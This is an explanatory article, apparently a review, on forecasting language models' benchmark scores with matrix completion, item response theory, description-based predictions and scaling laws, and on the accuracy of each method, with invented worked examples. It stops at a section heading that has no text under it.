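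The next step is to standardize each benchmark's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model, whether the benchmark is easy or hard.

BenchPress estimates the standardized score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as:

x̂(m, b) = x̄ + [x̄(m) − x̄] + [x̄(b) − x̄] + u₁(m)·v₁(b) + u₂(m)·v₂(b)

Here x̄ is the average of all known values, x̄(m) is the model's average and x̄(b) is the benchmark's average. The numbers u₁ and u₂ are specific to the model, and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. Without the two products, this is the model-plus-task formula from the BIG-bench tests.

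To find the hidden numbers, BenchPress minimizes

Σ(x − x̂)² + 0.1 · (Σu² + Σv²)

over the known scores. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and continues to alternate. The second term keeps the hidden numbers small unless the scores give good reason for large ones. BenchPress repeats this from ten random starting points and averages the results. Finally, it reverses the standardization and the logit to get back to an ordinary score.

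Suppose that an invented new model, Cedar, has three known scores and one missing score.

| Benchmark | Average logit | Standard deviation | Cedar's score | Cedar's logit | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.20 | 1.00 | 75 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Science questions | 0.85 | 0.80 | 80 | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| Coding | −0.40 | 1.20 | 45 | −0.20 | 0.17 |
| Web search | −0.80 | 1.10 | ? | | |

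Standardization makes every benchmark's average zero, so x̄ and x̄(b) are zero and only Cedar's average of 0.58 remains. Cedar scores above this average in mathematics and below it in coding. If other models with this profile tend to do well at web search, the fit might give Cedar the numbers 0.1 and 0.6 and web search the numbers 0.2 and 0.4. The correction is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26, and the standardized estimate is 0.58 + 0.26 = 0.84.

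Converting back gives a logit of −0.80 + 1.10 × 0.84 = 0.12, or a score of 53. A model of average strength would get 31, and Cedar's average alone would have given 46. Cedar's general strength therefore accounts for 15 of the 22 points above an average model, and the hidden factors add the other 7.

### Accuracy on hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of a transformation and a prediction method. For each model, they hid half of the known scores at random. Models have 31 scores on average, so the predictor usually had about 15 scores from the model itself, plus those of other models, including later ones. This resembles the random split on BIG-bench, except that the table has no results that differ only by one worked example.

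| Prediction | Median absolute error, in points |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average | about 10 |
| The average, adjusted for the model's strength | about 8 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, without names | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with names | 3.5 |

Some regression methods were about as accurate as BenchPress but couldn't predict every score, because some pairs of benchmarks had too few models with scores on both. A small neural network did worse, although the neural network had led on BIG-bench. Its typical error was about 9.6% of the true score, compared with 7.8% for BenchPress.

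The method also works on other collections. On a table from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public set of test results, the median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, a volunteer-maintained collection of results, it was 2.9 points, compared with 7.0. In August 2026, the researchers enlarged their own table to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, on which BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

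For someone choosing between two models, the order matters more than the exact scores. The researchers filled in the hidden cells and compared pairs of models on the same benchmark. The completed table had 84% of the pairs in the correct order, and 92% of those at least five points apart. It was less reliable for identifying the best models. On a typical benchmark, only 72% of the models that were truly in the top tenth were also in the top tenth of the completed table. All these comparisons mix real scores with predicted ones, and ordering the models correctly would be harder if every score were a prediction.

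### GPT-5.5 as a predictor

The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores. Each prompt included the known scores of the model being predicted and the results of five similar models, chosen by how closely their scores correlated with that model's. One version of the prompt named the models and benchmarks, while the other used labels such as "Benchmark A".

When GPT-5.5 was not given names, it was about as accurate as BenchPress, with a median error of 4.70 points compared with 4.63. With names, its median error fell to 3.50. Zeng and Papailiopoulos regard the version without names as the fair comparison, because the real scores may have been in GPT-5.5's training data.

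But names can also help legitimately. Someone who knows that a benchmark tests coding and that a model was built for coding can guess the score better without having seen it. The experiment doesn't separate this kind of knowledge from memorized results, but a test on scores published after GPT-5.5's training would.

### Newly released models

A developer who wants to predict a new model's scores can train the predictor only on earlier models. To test BenchPress under this constraint, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier (between 23 and 59, depending on its release date), then gave it 1, 5 or 10 randomly chosen scores of the new model. The median error across the 27 models was 9.20 points with 1 score, 4.83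 with 5 and 2.57 with 10.

The apparent improvement from five to ten revealed scores is partly an effect of the calculation, because the researchers include the revealed scores in the median error and count their errors as zero. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores. With ten revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the other eleven. The reported error of 0.5 points is roughly the error of the best prediction, and a typical prediction's error must be larger.

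The effect is smaller for models with many scores, which makes it visible in the results.

| Model | Known scores | Error with 1 revealed | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

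With ten scores revealed, errors are below 2 points for all seven models with 25 or fewer scores and above 4 points for all three models with more than 60. An error of 4 to 6 points is therefore a better estimate than 2.57 of what a developer could expect after ten tests. The zeros hardly affect the figure for one revealed score, and they can't explain all of the drop between one and five.

The cut-off date applies only to each model's release, so an older model's row may contain scores measured after the new model came out. The researchers also chose the number of factors and the other settings using the whole table, including the 27 models.

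The researchers then looked for the five benchmarks that would be most useful to run on a new model. The best set was GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). From these, BenchPress reconstructed the models' published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. With a set restricted to inexpensive tests, the median error was 4.55 points. Both figures count the revealed scores as having zero error, and the researchers selected the benchmarks on the same table they used for the test. They warn that the figures don't estimate the error for future models.

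### Which scores are hard to predict

The error for the model that was hardest to predict was about 40 times as large as for the easiest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons why the error differed between models and between benchmarks, in some cases by removing part of the table and predicting again.

Scores were easier to predict for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, than for other models, and easier for high-scoring models than for low-scoring ones. Predictions were also more accurate when the table contained another model with a very similar pattern of scores. The number of parameters made no clear difference, though only 25 models had a published size. Removing the developer's other models had no clear effect either, so a similar model from another developer seems to work about as well.

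Predictions for new models are also more accurate when the table includes recent models. The researchers predicted the remaining scores of the newest third of the models from three revealed scores each, training on either the oldest third or the middle third. The middle third gave better predictions because its models are closer in ability to the newest ones and have scores on more of the same tests. A predictor will therefore get worse as new models arrive unless it is updated.

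Benchmarks were harder to predict when few models had been tested on them, when their scores varied widely, and when no other benchmark correlated closely with them. A suite of safety tests had the weakest link to any other benchmark. Its highest correlation was 0.62, with HumanEval, a coding test. ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether a model can use software tools, was also weakly correlated with other benchmarks, and predicting its scores from its closest match gave a median error of 11 points.

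The median benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match, but some of these correlations can be misleading because they are based on very few models. GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, has a correlation of 0.99 with the web-search test WideSearch across only five models, all among the strongest available. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, in which the generally stronger model tends to score higher on every benchmark.

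The difficulty with widely varying scores is relevant to emergent tasks, because scores vary widely on a benchmark that older models fail and newer ones pass. But the researchers did not label any benchmarks as emergent, so their results can't show how large the prediction error is near the threshold where models begin to pass.

According to the BenchPress paper, the method isn't designed to predict scores for a model stronger than every model in the table. The paper describes observational scaling laws as the better choice for that purpose. These laws estimate a task score from a fixed set of standard benchmarks.

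### Estimating the error in advance

An evaluator who wants to skip a test needs to know how far to trust the predicted score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second predictor to estimate the size of BenchPress's error for each empty cell. It uses two kinds of information:

- how much BenchPress's prediction differs from those of 14 alternatives, including versions of BenchPress with other settings
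- how much relevant data the table contains, such as the number of scores for the model and the benchmark, and the correlation with their closest matches

The training data for this estimator are the errors on other hidden scores. It never sees the score whose error it has to estimate.

The error estimates are useful for sorting predictions. BenchPress's median error was 1.8 points in the 20% of cells with the lowest estimated error, 3.1 in the 60% with the lowest, and 4.6 overall. An evaluator could accept the predictions with the lowest estimated error and run the tests for the rest.

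The researchers also turned the error estimates into ranges. For example, if 90% of past errors were at most 2.5 times their estimates, a cell with an estimated error of 4 points would get a range of 10 points on either side of the prediction. The actual ranges are 27 points wide when they aim to contain the true score 90% of the time, and 35 points wide for 95%. Half of the predictions may be within 4.6 points of the true score, but someone who needs to avoid a large miss has to allow for errors about three times that size.

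The predicted ranges narrow as more models are scored on a benchmark. In a test on 23 benchmarks, the range for 80% certainty shrank from 32 to 23 points when the number of models with known scores on the benchmark rose from 5 to 20. Predictions are therefore least certain for new benchmarks, which have few known scores and where predictions would save the most work.

### Using individual answers

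A table of scores omits the models' answers. Two models that both score 60 may have failed on different questions, or given very different answers to the same ones. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses stored answers to measure how similar models are, with a method called the Product Kernel Perspective Space.

They first convert every question and every answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. To compare two models, they take every pair of a question that one model answered and a question that the other answered, and average the similarity of the answers, giving more weight to pairs of similar questions:

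A(i, j) = Σ k(q, q′) · r(a, a′) / Σ k(q, q′)

Here *k* measures how similar questions *q* and *q′* are, and *r* measures how similar the models' answers *a* and *a′* are. Two models can be compared even if they haven't answered any of the same questions, for example if Alder has answered one set of algebra problems and Birch another.

The researchers use these similarities to place the models on a map with eight dimensions. To predict a model's score on a task it hasn't taken, they average the scores of the five nearest models that have taken it. They can also combine this estimate with one from matrix completion.

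They tested the method on 18 HELM tasks and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. In the main comparison, each model had results for about half the tasks, based on half of each task's questions. The predictor was given no results from other models by the same developer, a stricter condition than in the BenchPress tests. The errors below are averages in points, so large misses affect them more than they affect BenchPress's medians.

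| Collection | Models in the table | Matrix completion alone | Stored answers alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 10 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| HELM | 93 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Every Eval Ever | 45 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

The answers help most when there are few models, because matrix completion then has too little data to estimate its factors. With all 93 HELM models, the combined method gained half a point and was better on 9 of the 18 tasks, no more than expected by chance. On the Every Eval Ever data, it was better on every task, even with all 45 models.

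The method also helps evaluators who can run only a very short test. On HELM, scoring a model on a single question per task gave an average error of 29 points. Using the answer to that question to place the model on the map reduced the error to 14 points. However, the method requires saved answers to individual questions, and most public leaderboards publish only scores.

### A general-purpose completion model

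In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial matrices with missing cells. MatrixFormer fills in real tables in one pass, without being retrained for each one, whether they contain film ratings, economic data or benchmark scores.

The experiments on benchmark scores used four existing tables. Each round withheld about a tenth of the models, revealed each one's scores on up to 15 selected tasks, and predicted its other scores. The remaining models, older and newer, stayed in the table. The experiments compared MatrixFormer with kernel ridge regression, a standard method that fits smooth curves to the known scores.

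| Table | Models | Tasks | Cells filled | Higher R² with 15 tasks selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, February 2026 version | 83 | 49 | 34% | MatrixFormer |
| Merged from nine collections | 118 | 114 | 31% | MatrixFormer |
| MTEB, tests for text-comparison models | 263 | 56 | 77% | Kernel ridge |
| MMLU, by subject | 5,452 | 57 | 100% | Kernel ridge |

MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse tables and worse on the two fuller ones. General training on incomplete matrices may help most when a table has little data of its own, but four tables are too few to be sure. The BenchPress result also calls for caution because models in that table have only about 17 scores on average, so few may remain to be predicted after 15 tasks.

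### Mixed settings, missing scores and contamination

All these predictors treat published scores as correct, although developers measure them in different ways. A score can depend on the wording of the prompt, the software that runs the test, and how long the model is allowed to reason. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite differences of 1 to 3 points between repeated runs of the same test, and of more than 5 points between testing programs. Their data include two official scores for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 AIME, 100 from the announcement and 99 from another document, and they had to pick one. Even a perfect predictor couldn't remove the error caused by these differences in measurement.

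A large share of the scores in the table come from the models' own developers, who have an interest in the result and may report scores that are too favourable. The researchers say in one place that roughly half of the scores come from other sources, and in another that roughly a fifth do.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. Suppose a developer runs 40 benchmarks and publishes the 30 best results. A predictor would overestimate the model's general strength from those 30 and would probably predict the other ten too high. The usual test can't reveal this mistake, because it hides some of the published scores and checks how well the predictor recovers them. The prediction ranges have the same problem, since the researchers adjusted them using errors on published scores. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that they also removed results at random, whereas real gaps depend on the developer,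 the release date and how well people expect a model to do.

Contamination means that a model's training text included a benchmark's questions, or something close to them. If this happens to one model, its score will be higher than its other results suggest, and an accurate prediction of its real ability will look like an error. If it happens to most models, the predictor will be fitted to inflated scores and will predict one for a new model that wasn't trained on the questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention a related possibility, that their second factor may partly reflect how much each model was trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. They recommend continuing to run tests because contamination can't be detected from predicted scores, but real results can expose it.

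## Predicting scores on tasks the predictor has not seen

BenchPress can estimate a score only on a benchmark that other models have already taken. Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped every benchmark with fewer than eight scores, and every withheld task in the BIG-bench tests still had scores from other model families. A new task's column in the score matrix is empty. Suppose a hypothetical model, Cedar, scores 0.6 standard deviations above the average model on other benchmarks. Converting that into a score on the new task requires the average and standard deviation of models' scores on that task. Neither can be calculated from an empty column, so Cedar might score 5 or 95.

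Scores are easier to predict for a new model than for a new task, because the model's developer can run a few existing benchmarks on it. Running existing models on a new task would provide similar information, but this costs money and is impossible until someone has written the questions. Researchers have therefore tried to predict scores from a written description of the task, features of its questions, or a model's answers to a few questions.

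### Predicting from a written description

*Look Before You Leap* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can predict a score from a description of the task and test conditions, without seeing any of the questions. Its dataset, PRECOG, pairs 2,290 descriptions with scores from published papers.

A language model wrote each description from the paper that reported the score and the paper that introduced the test questions. The description covers the task, the origin of the data, the scoring rule, the style of prompt and any signs of difficulty, such as long texts, but omits the dataset's name and all results. The researchers checked 30 descriptions by hand and found no dataset names or performance figures.

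In one test, GPT-4.1 has to choose between two kinds of method for solving an equation. The equations look as if they need the more elaborate method, but become easy once simplified. The predictor estimated that GPT-4.1 would get 32% right, and it got 21.7%. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the predictor correctly predicted that the questions would mislead the model.

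The table gives the average size of the error in points. The first row shows the error from guessing the average of all the true scores, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

| Predictor | Papers from 2023–2024 | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all true scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of tasks with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.6 |

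Only GPT-5 did much better than guessing the average. Seven computer scientists, most of them graduate students, each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 on the same records.

GPT-5 also output a confidence level for each prediction. On tasks scored by accuracy, its error fell to 9.9 points when the researchers kept only the high-confidence predictions. The confidence levels are therefore useful for sorting predictions, though this doesn't show that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

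The main threat to these results is leakage, since the scores may have been in GPT-5's training data. Park and colleagues took the 2025 records from papers published after the models' training cutoff, and the error on these was no higher than on the older papers. They also built a search tool that could not return a record's source papers. GPT-5's built-in web search had made about 70% of those papers identifiable. With the restricted tool, the error fell only from 14.7 to 14.0 points, so most of the accuracy came from the description and what GPT-5 had already learned.

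In a stricter test, the researchers collected new papers each day between 5 and 23 September 2025 and had GPT-5 predict their results before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 could search the web, but the researchers discarded any prediction for which it had found the paper itself. On 79 results from 52 papers, the average error was 14.0 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. For the 23 predictions with a stated confidence above 50%, the average error was 9.3 points.

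These tests make leakage an unlikely explanation, but not everything in them was new to the predictor. All the 2025 records in PRECOG concern GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which other papers had tested extensively. About two thirds of those records also use a dataset from an earlier paper, which GPT-5 might recognize even without its name. Recognizing a dataset doesn't seem to help much, since the error was 15.1 points on new datasets and 14.7 on established ones. However, familiarity with the two models could make a large difference, so we can't tell from the 2025 records how well the method would work for a model with no published results.

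Park and colleagues recommend the method for planning a study. It can help distinguish a task on which a model would score 40 to 50 from one on which it would score about 80, but it can't distinguish a score of 73.2 from one of 74.0.

### Item response theory

If the questions already exist, a predictor can use them instead of a summary. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gives the probability of a correct answer as:

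p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is the question's discrimination, which controls how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The simplest version sets α to 1 for every question.

Suppose that Cedar has an ability of 1 and takes a test with three questions, each with a discrimination of 1.

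| Question | Difficulty | Cedar (ability 1) | A stronger model (ability 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Expected score | | 50% | 65% |

The expected score is the average of the three probabilities, and it rises gradually with ability because the questions differ in difficulty. But if all three questions had a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 4, Cedar would score 12% and the stronger model 88%. Anyone who knows the difficulty and discrimination of the questions can easily predict a jump like this.

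But these values normally come from other models' answers. If every model so far has failed a question, we can tell that it is too hard for them but not by how much. If no model has tried it, the formula can't be used. Item response theory therefore has the same problem with an empty column as matrix completion, unless the question's difficulty can be found another way.

### Rating what a question demands

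In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate the demands of each question. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's thoughts, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. For example, one classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other people's thoughts and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

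Two of the 18 scales measure other things that make a question harder. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorized common ones. The other is volume, because ten easy sums leave more room for error than one. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer, which distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open ones.

The rated collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses a similar set of ratings to choose small test sets, GPT-4o assigns the levels. GPT-4o was also the easiest of the 15 tested models to predict. This doesn't show that the ratings mainly reflect what GPT-4o itself finds difficult, because it was also the easiest for two predictors that didn't use the ratings.

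Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model, using the 19 numbers to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Each forest learned only from its own model's answers. Withholding a benchmark therefore tested prediction for an empty column, because the forest had no answers to that benchmark from any model. It still had its own model's answers to thousands of other questions.

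The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two comparison methods used the text of the question directly. One averaged numerical representations of its words, and the other trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict success.

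| Predictor | Random questions withheld | Whole tasks withheld | Whole benchmarks withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | Much lower |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | Much lower |

The trained Llama model predicted scores as accurately as the ratings did on familiar tasks, but its accuracy fell more on new ones, probably because it had learned to recognize features of particular tasks. The ratings transfer better because a demand for logical reasoning is the same in a law exam as in a puzzle.

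Even so, the ratings predict less accurately on new benchmarks. AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the data. Some benchmarks combine demands in ways that no other benchmark does, and few questions are hard enough that the strongest models fail them. The researchers expect broader data to reverse most of the drop, but they haven't tested this.

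The predicted probabilities also differed from the actual success rates by an average of only about 1 point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. This is encouraging for predicting a whole score, but the error on a single benchmark could be larger than 4 points because overestimates on some questions can cancel underestimates on others.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) examined whether models' abilities in narrow mathematical skills carry over between benchmarks. It estimated these abilities on three mathematics benchmarks and compared the model rankings from each pair. Of the 19 skills with enough questions to compare, 14 had a rank correlation above 0.5 in every pair.

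### Learning difficulty from the wording

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, replace the ratings with a version of item response theory that reads the question. They first convert each question's text into a list of numbers, *e*, so that similar questions have similar lists. A small neural network, φ, then reduces this to a few hidden features. For model *i* and question *j*, the probability of a correct answer is:

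p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = αᵢ + uᵢ · φ(eⱼ)

In this formula, αᵢ is no longer a discrimination but the logit of the model's general success rate on the kind of task. The list uᵢ gives how much each hidden feature helps or hurts the model. The formula can be applied to a new question that no model has answered, because the question's features come from its wording.

The researchers used 11 scenarios from HELM, which are groups of questions that test skills such as mathematics and factual recall. They trained the predictor on 80% of the questions in one scenario, then had it predict the models' answers to the other 20% and to questions from the other ten scenarios. The predictor had seen the same models in training, but only on one scenario.

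They measured two kinds of AUC, and these gave very different results.

| What the predictor has to rank | New questions, same scenario | Questions from another scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Models, on the same question | High | Varies widely, sometimes fairly high |
| Questions, for the same model | High | Much closer to 0.5 |

Ranking models is understandably easier than predicting which questions they will fail. A strong model tends to do better than a weak one on almost any question, so a predictor can rank models fairly well by general ability even if it has learned nothing about the new scenario. To predict failures on individual questions, it must know what makes those questions hard, and what makes a factual question hard may be irrelevant in algebra.

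The drop is larger than it looks, because Shang and colleagues summarize each set of results by its 90th percentile. If that value is close to 0.5 for ranking questions, nine in ten models have an AUC at or below it. Their test is also harder than the one with rated demands, since they trained on one scenario at a time, while Zhou and colleagues trained on all the benchmarks they hadn't withheld. The difference between 0.75 and values near 0.5 may therefore come from the variety of the training questions as much as from the ratings.

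### Running a few questions

The remaining option is to test the model on a few questions and infer its other scores. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) introduces WILD, a dataset built for this purpose from 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions across 163 tasks. Given a model's answers to 16 questions, the paper's method predicted that model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 points.

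The method uses item response theory with several abilities per model, one of which affects every question. This general ability matters most, since a single factor explains almost 70% of the variation in the answers. The researchers estimated every question's difficulty from the answers of 55 models, then tested the method on the other ten. They did this for 20 random splits of the models.

The method chooses each question for a new model based on the model's earlier answers. A question is more informative about a model's ability when the outcome is uncertain. In the single-ability version, the information from a question is α²p(1 − p), so a question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance. With several abilities, the method chooses the questions that most reduce the uncertainty in the scores it has to predict.

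The selection method can also take cost into account, since questions differ greatly in length. A question about faulty tables costs about 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. Favouring questions that give more information for their cost reduced the text needed for an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens (word fragments) to 22,000. Choosing questions by cost alone worked much worse.

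Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because the researchers measured each true score on 128 questions, and such a score varies by chance. For a model that would get 70% right in the long run, even a perfect prediction would miss the measured score by about 3 points on average. This may be one reason using 128 questions instead of 16 reduced the error only from just under 7 points to just under 6.

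However, the 112 tasks were new only to the model being tested. The other 55 models had answered all their questions, so the method already had data on how difficult each task was. It would have no such data for a task that no model had taken. Someone would first have to run many models on that task, which takes far more work than asking 16 questions.

The method also can't predict that a new model will be the first to solve a question, which matters for emergent abilities. If all 55 models fail a question, their answers can't be used to estimate its difficulty, so Krumdick and colleagues remove it from the fitting and predict that the new model will fail it too. This prediction is usually right.

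### When the new model is stronger

The random splits in WILD make the test models similar to the training models. Seventeen of the 65 models are Qwen models, so a Qwen model in the test set usually has many relatives in the training data. The strongest models are also usually in the training data. A developer with a new flagship model has fewer comparable models to predict from.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how much this matters by comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Each method predicted a new model's score on the whole benchmark from at most 50 of the model's answers. The questions come from the benchmark being predicted, so the task is even more familiar than in the WILD tests.

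The simplest way to estimate a model's full score is to run it on 50 random questions and report the percentage correct. For a model whose true score is 50%, the average error is about 5.6 points. A small addition is to predict the full score from those answers, using a regression on earlier models' results. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, this reduced the error by an average of 37% and worked better than most of the elaborate methods. Choosing the questions carefully made little difference.

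Zhang and colleagues then trained the methods on the weaker models and tested them on the strongest. Most methods no longer beat simply using the percentage of correct answers on a random sample of questions. In one experiment on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, all the earlier models scored below 80%. The regression still helped for new models scoring below 80%, but its predictions were much worse for those scoring higher. More generally, the methods were less accurate when a new model's answers differed from those of earlier models, while the simple percentage was equally accurate either way.

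One method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, did better than the plain percentage in both tests. It predicts the new model's result on every question, then corrects the average using the questions the model has already answered. For example, suppose it predicts 70% on the whole benchmark. On the 50 questions the model has answered, it predicted 68%, but the model got 76%. The corrected estimate is 70 + (76 − 68), or 78%. This correction keeps the earlier models from badly skewing the estimate. However, the method's advantage over the plain percentage was modest and shrank as the new models became stronger.

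Krumdick and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model that isn't in WILD, and found that letting it reason at length didn't clearly make its scores harder to predict. But they used only one model and 16 tasks, so Zhang and colleagues' broader results are stronger evidence.

### What each method needs to know

Helm and colleagues treat testing a model on a few questions and predicting its missing scores as the same problem, because both usually use earlier models' answers. The methods in this table differ mainly in whether they need earlier models' answers on the new task.

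| Method | Needed from the new task | Needed from the model being predicted | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description read by GPT-5 | A description | Published results elsewhere, in the tests so far | About 15 points |
| Rated demands | The questions | Thousands of answers on other tasks | AUC of 0.75 for single answers on a new benchmark |
| Question wording | The questions | Many answers in another scenario | AUC often near 0.5 when ranking questions |
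| 50 random questions | Questions with known answers | Its answers to those 50 | About 6 points at most, on average |
| Regression on random questions | Answers from many earlier models | Its answers to up to 50 | 37% less than random questions alone, if the models are similar |
| Item response theory on WILD | Answers from 55 earlier models | Its answers to 16 questions on other tasks | Under 7 points |

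An AUC can't be converted into an error in points, so the predictors of single answers can't be compared directly with the others. A forecast made from a description can, however, be compared with a very short test. If a model's true score is 50%, estimating it from seven random questions gives an average error of about 16 points, close to GPT-5's error when predicting from a description. Anyone who can write and mark a few dozen questions will therefore usually learn more by running them than by asking for a forecast.

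Someone who wants to know how a future model will do on a new task can't run any questions on it yet. Predictions from rated demands also need the model's own earlier answers. A predictor could still use a description of the task, but GPT-5's accuracy on PRECOG was measured by predicting the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were already well known.

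## Extrapolating from weaker to stronger models

A developer planning a larger model often already has a test and smaller models' scores on it. The obvious way to forecast the larger model's score is to fit a curve to the existing scores and extend it. Researchers back-test such forecasts by hiding the scores of the strongest existing models, fitting the curve to the weaker ones and measuring how far it misses the hidden scores. The network that missed PaLM's scores by 27 points was trained on tens of thousands of records, but it had no built-in assumption about how scores rise with scale. A curve needs only a few dozen records because the researcher chooses its shape in advance, but it works only if that shape is right.

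### Curves based on training compute

Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) was an early large back-test. It covered 36 models of 11 designs, whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude.

Raw compute is a poor measure of scale because a developer can waste it by training a huge model on too little text. Epoch AI therefore estimated each model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training text, then converted that loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of size and text. An oversized model's scaled compute is lower than the compute actually used to train it.

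The next step was to fit an S-curve to the scores. Its basic form is:

score = σ(α + β · log C), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here C is scaled compute, β controls how steeply the score rises, and α controls where the rise happens. The logistic function σ, also used in item response theory, starts flat, climbs, and flattens again near full marks. For multiple-choice tests, the bottom of the curve must be at chance level instead of zero.

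On two collections of tasks, BIG-bench Hard and MMLU, the curve missed the hidden overall scores by an average of 6 points when extrapolated one order of magnitude past the fitted models, roughly the step from GPT-3 to PaLM. The error was larger for longer extrapolations.

Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict than overall scores, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an overall score. The error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks but far larger for some, especially those with multiple-choice scoring.

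Epoch AI also found that the curve can't be extrapolated reliably until some models have made progress on the task. If every fitted model scores near the bottom, a gentle S-curve and a steep one fit the data almost equally well but predict very different scores for the next model.

### Observational scaling laws

Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore predicts performance from models' scores on standard benchmarks instead of from compute.

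The researchers collected scores for 77 base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks included MMLU, HumanEval (coding) and GSM8K (math word problems). Less than 1% of the scores were missing, a much smaller share than in the table used for BenchPress.

They then used principal component analysis, a standard method that replaces many related measurements with a few weighted sums, called components, chosen to keep as much of the variation among the models as possible. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in the eight scores, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all eight scores. The second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly weights coding.

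For a new task, they fit a logistic curve to the components instead of to compute:

score = h · σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁ to S₃ are a model's three components, and the β values set how much each one matters for the task. h, which is between 0.8 and 1, allows for a small adjustment at the end of the scale. Its best value was 1 in most experiments.

The standard back-test fits the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² operations), then predicts the performance of the other 30. The component weights are also calculated from the 47 models alone, so they contain no information from the stronger models.

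This cut-off separates models by compute, not by ability or date, so the fitted group can include a recent small model that is better than an old large one. On two arithmetic tasks, so many of the fitted models scored near 100% that the test was trivial. The researchers lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its usual value for those tasks and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks.

### One prediction worked through

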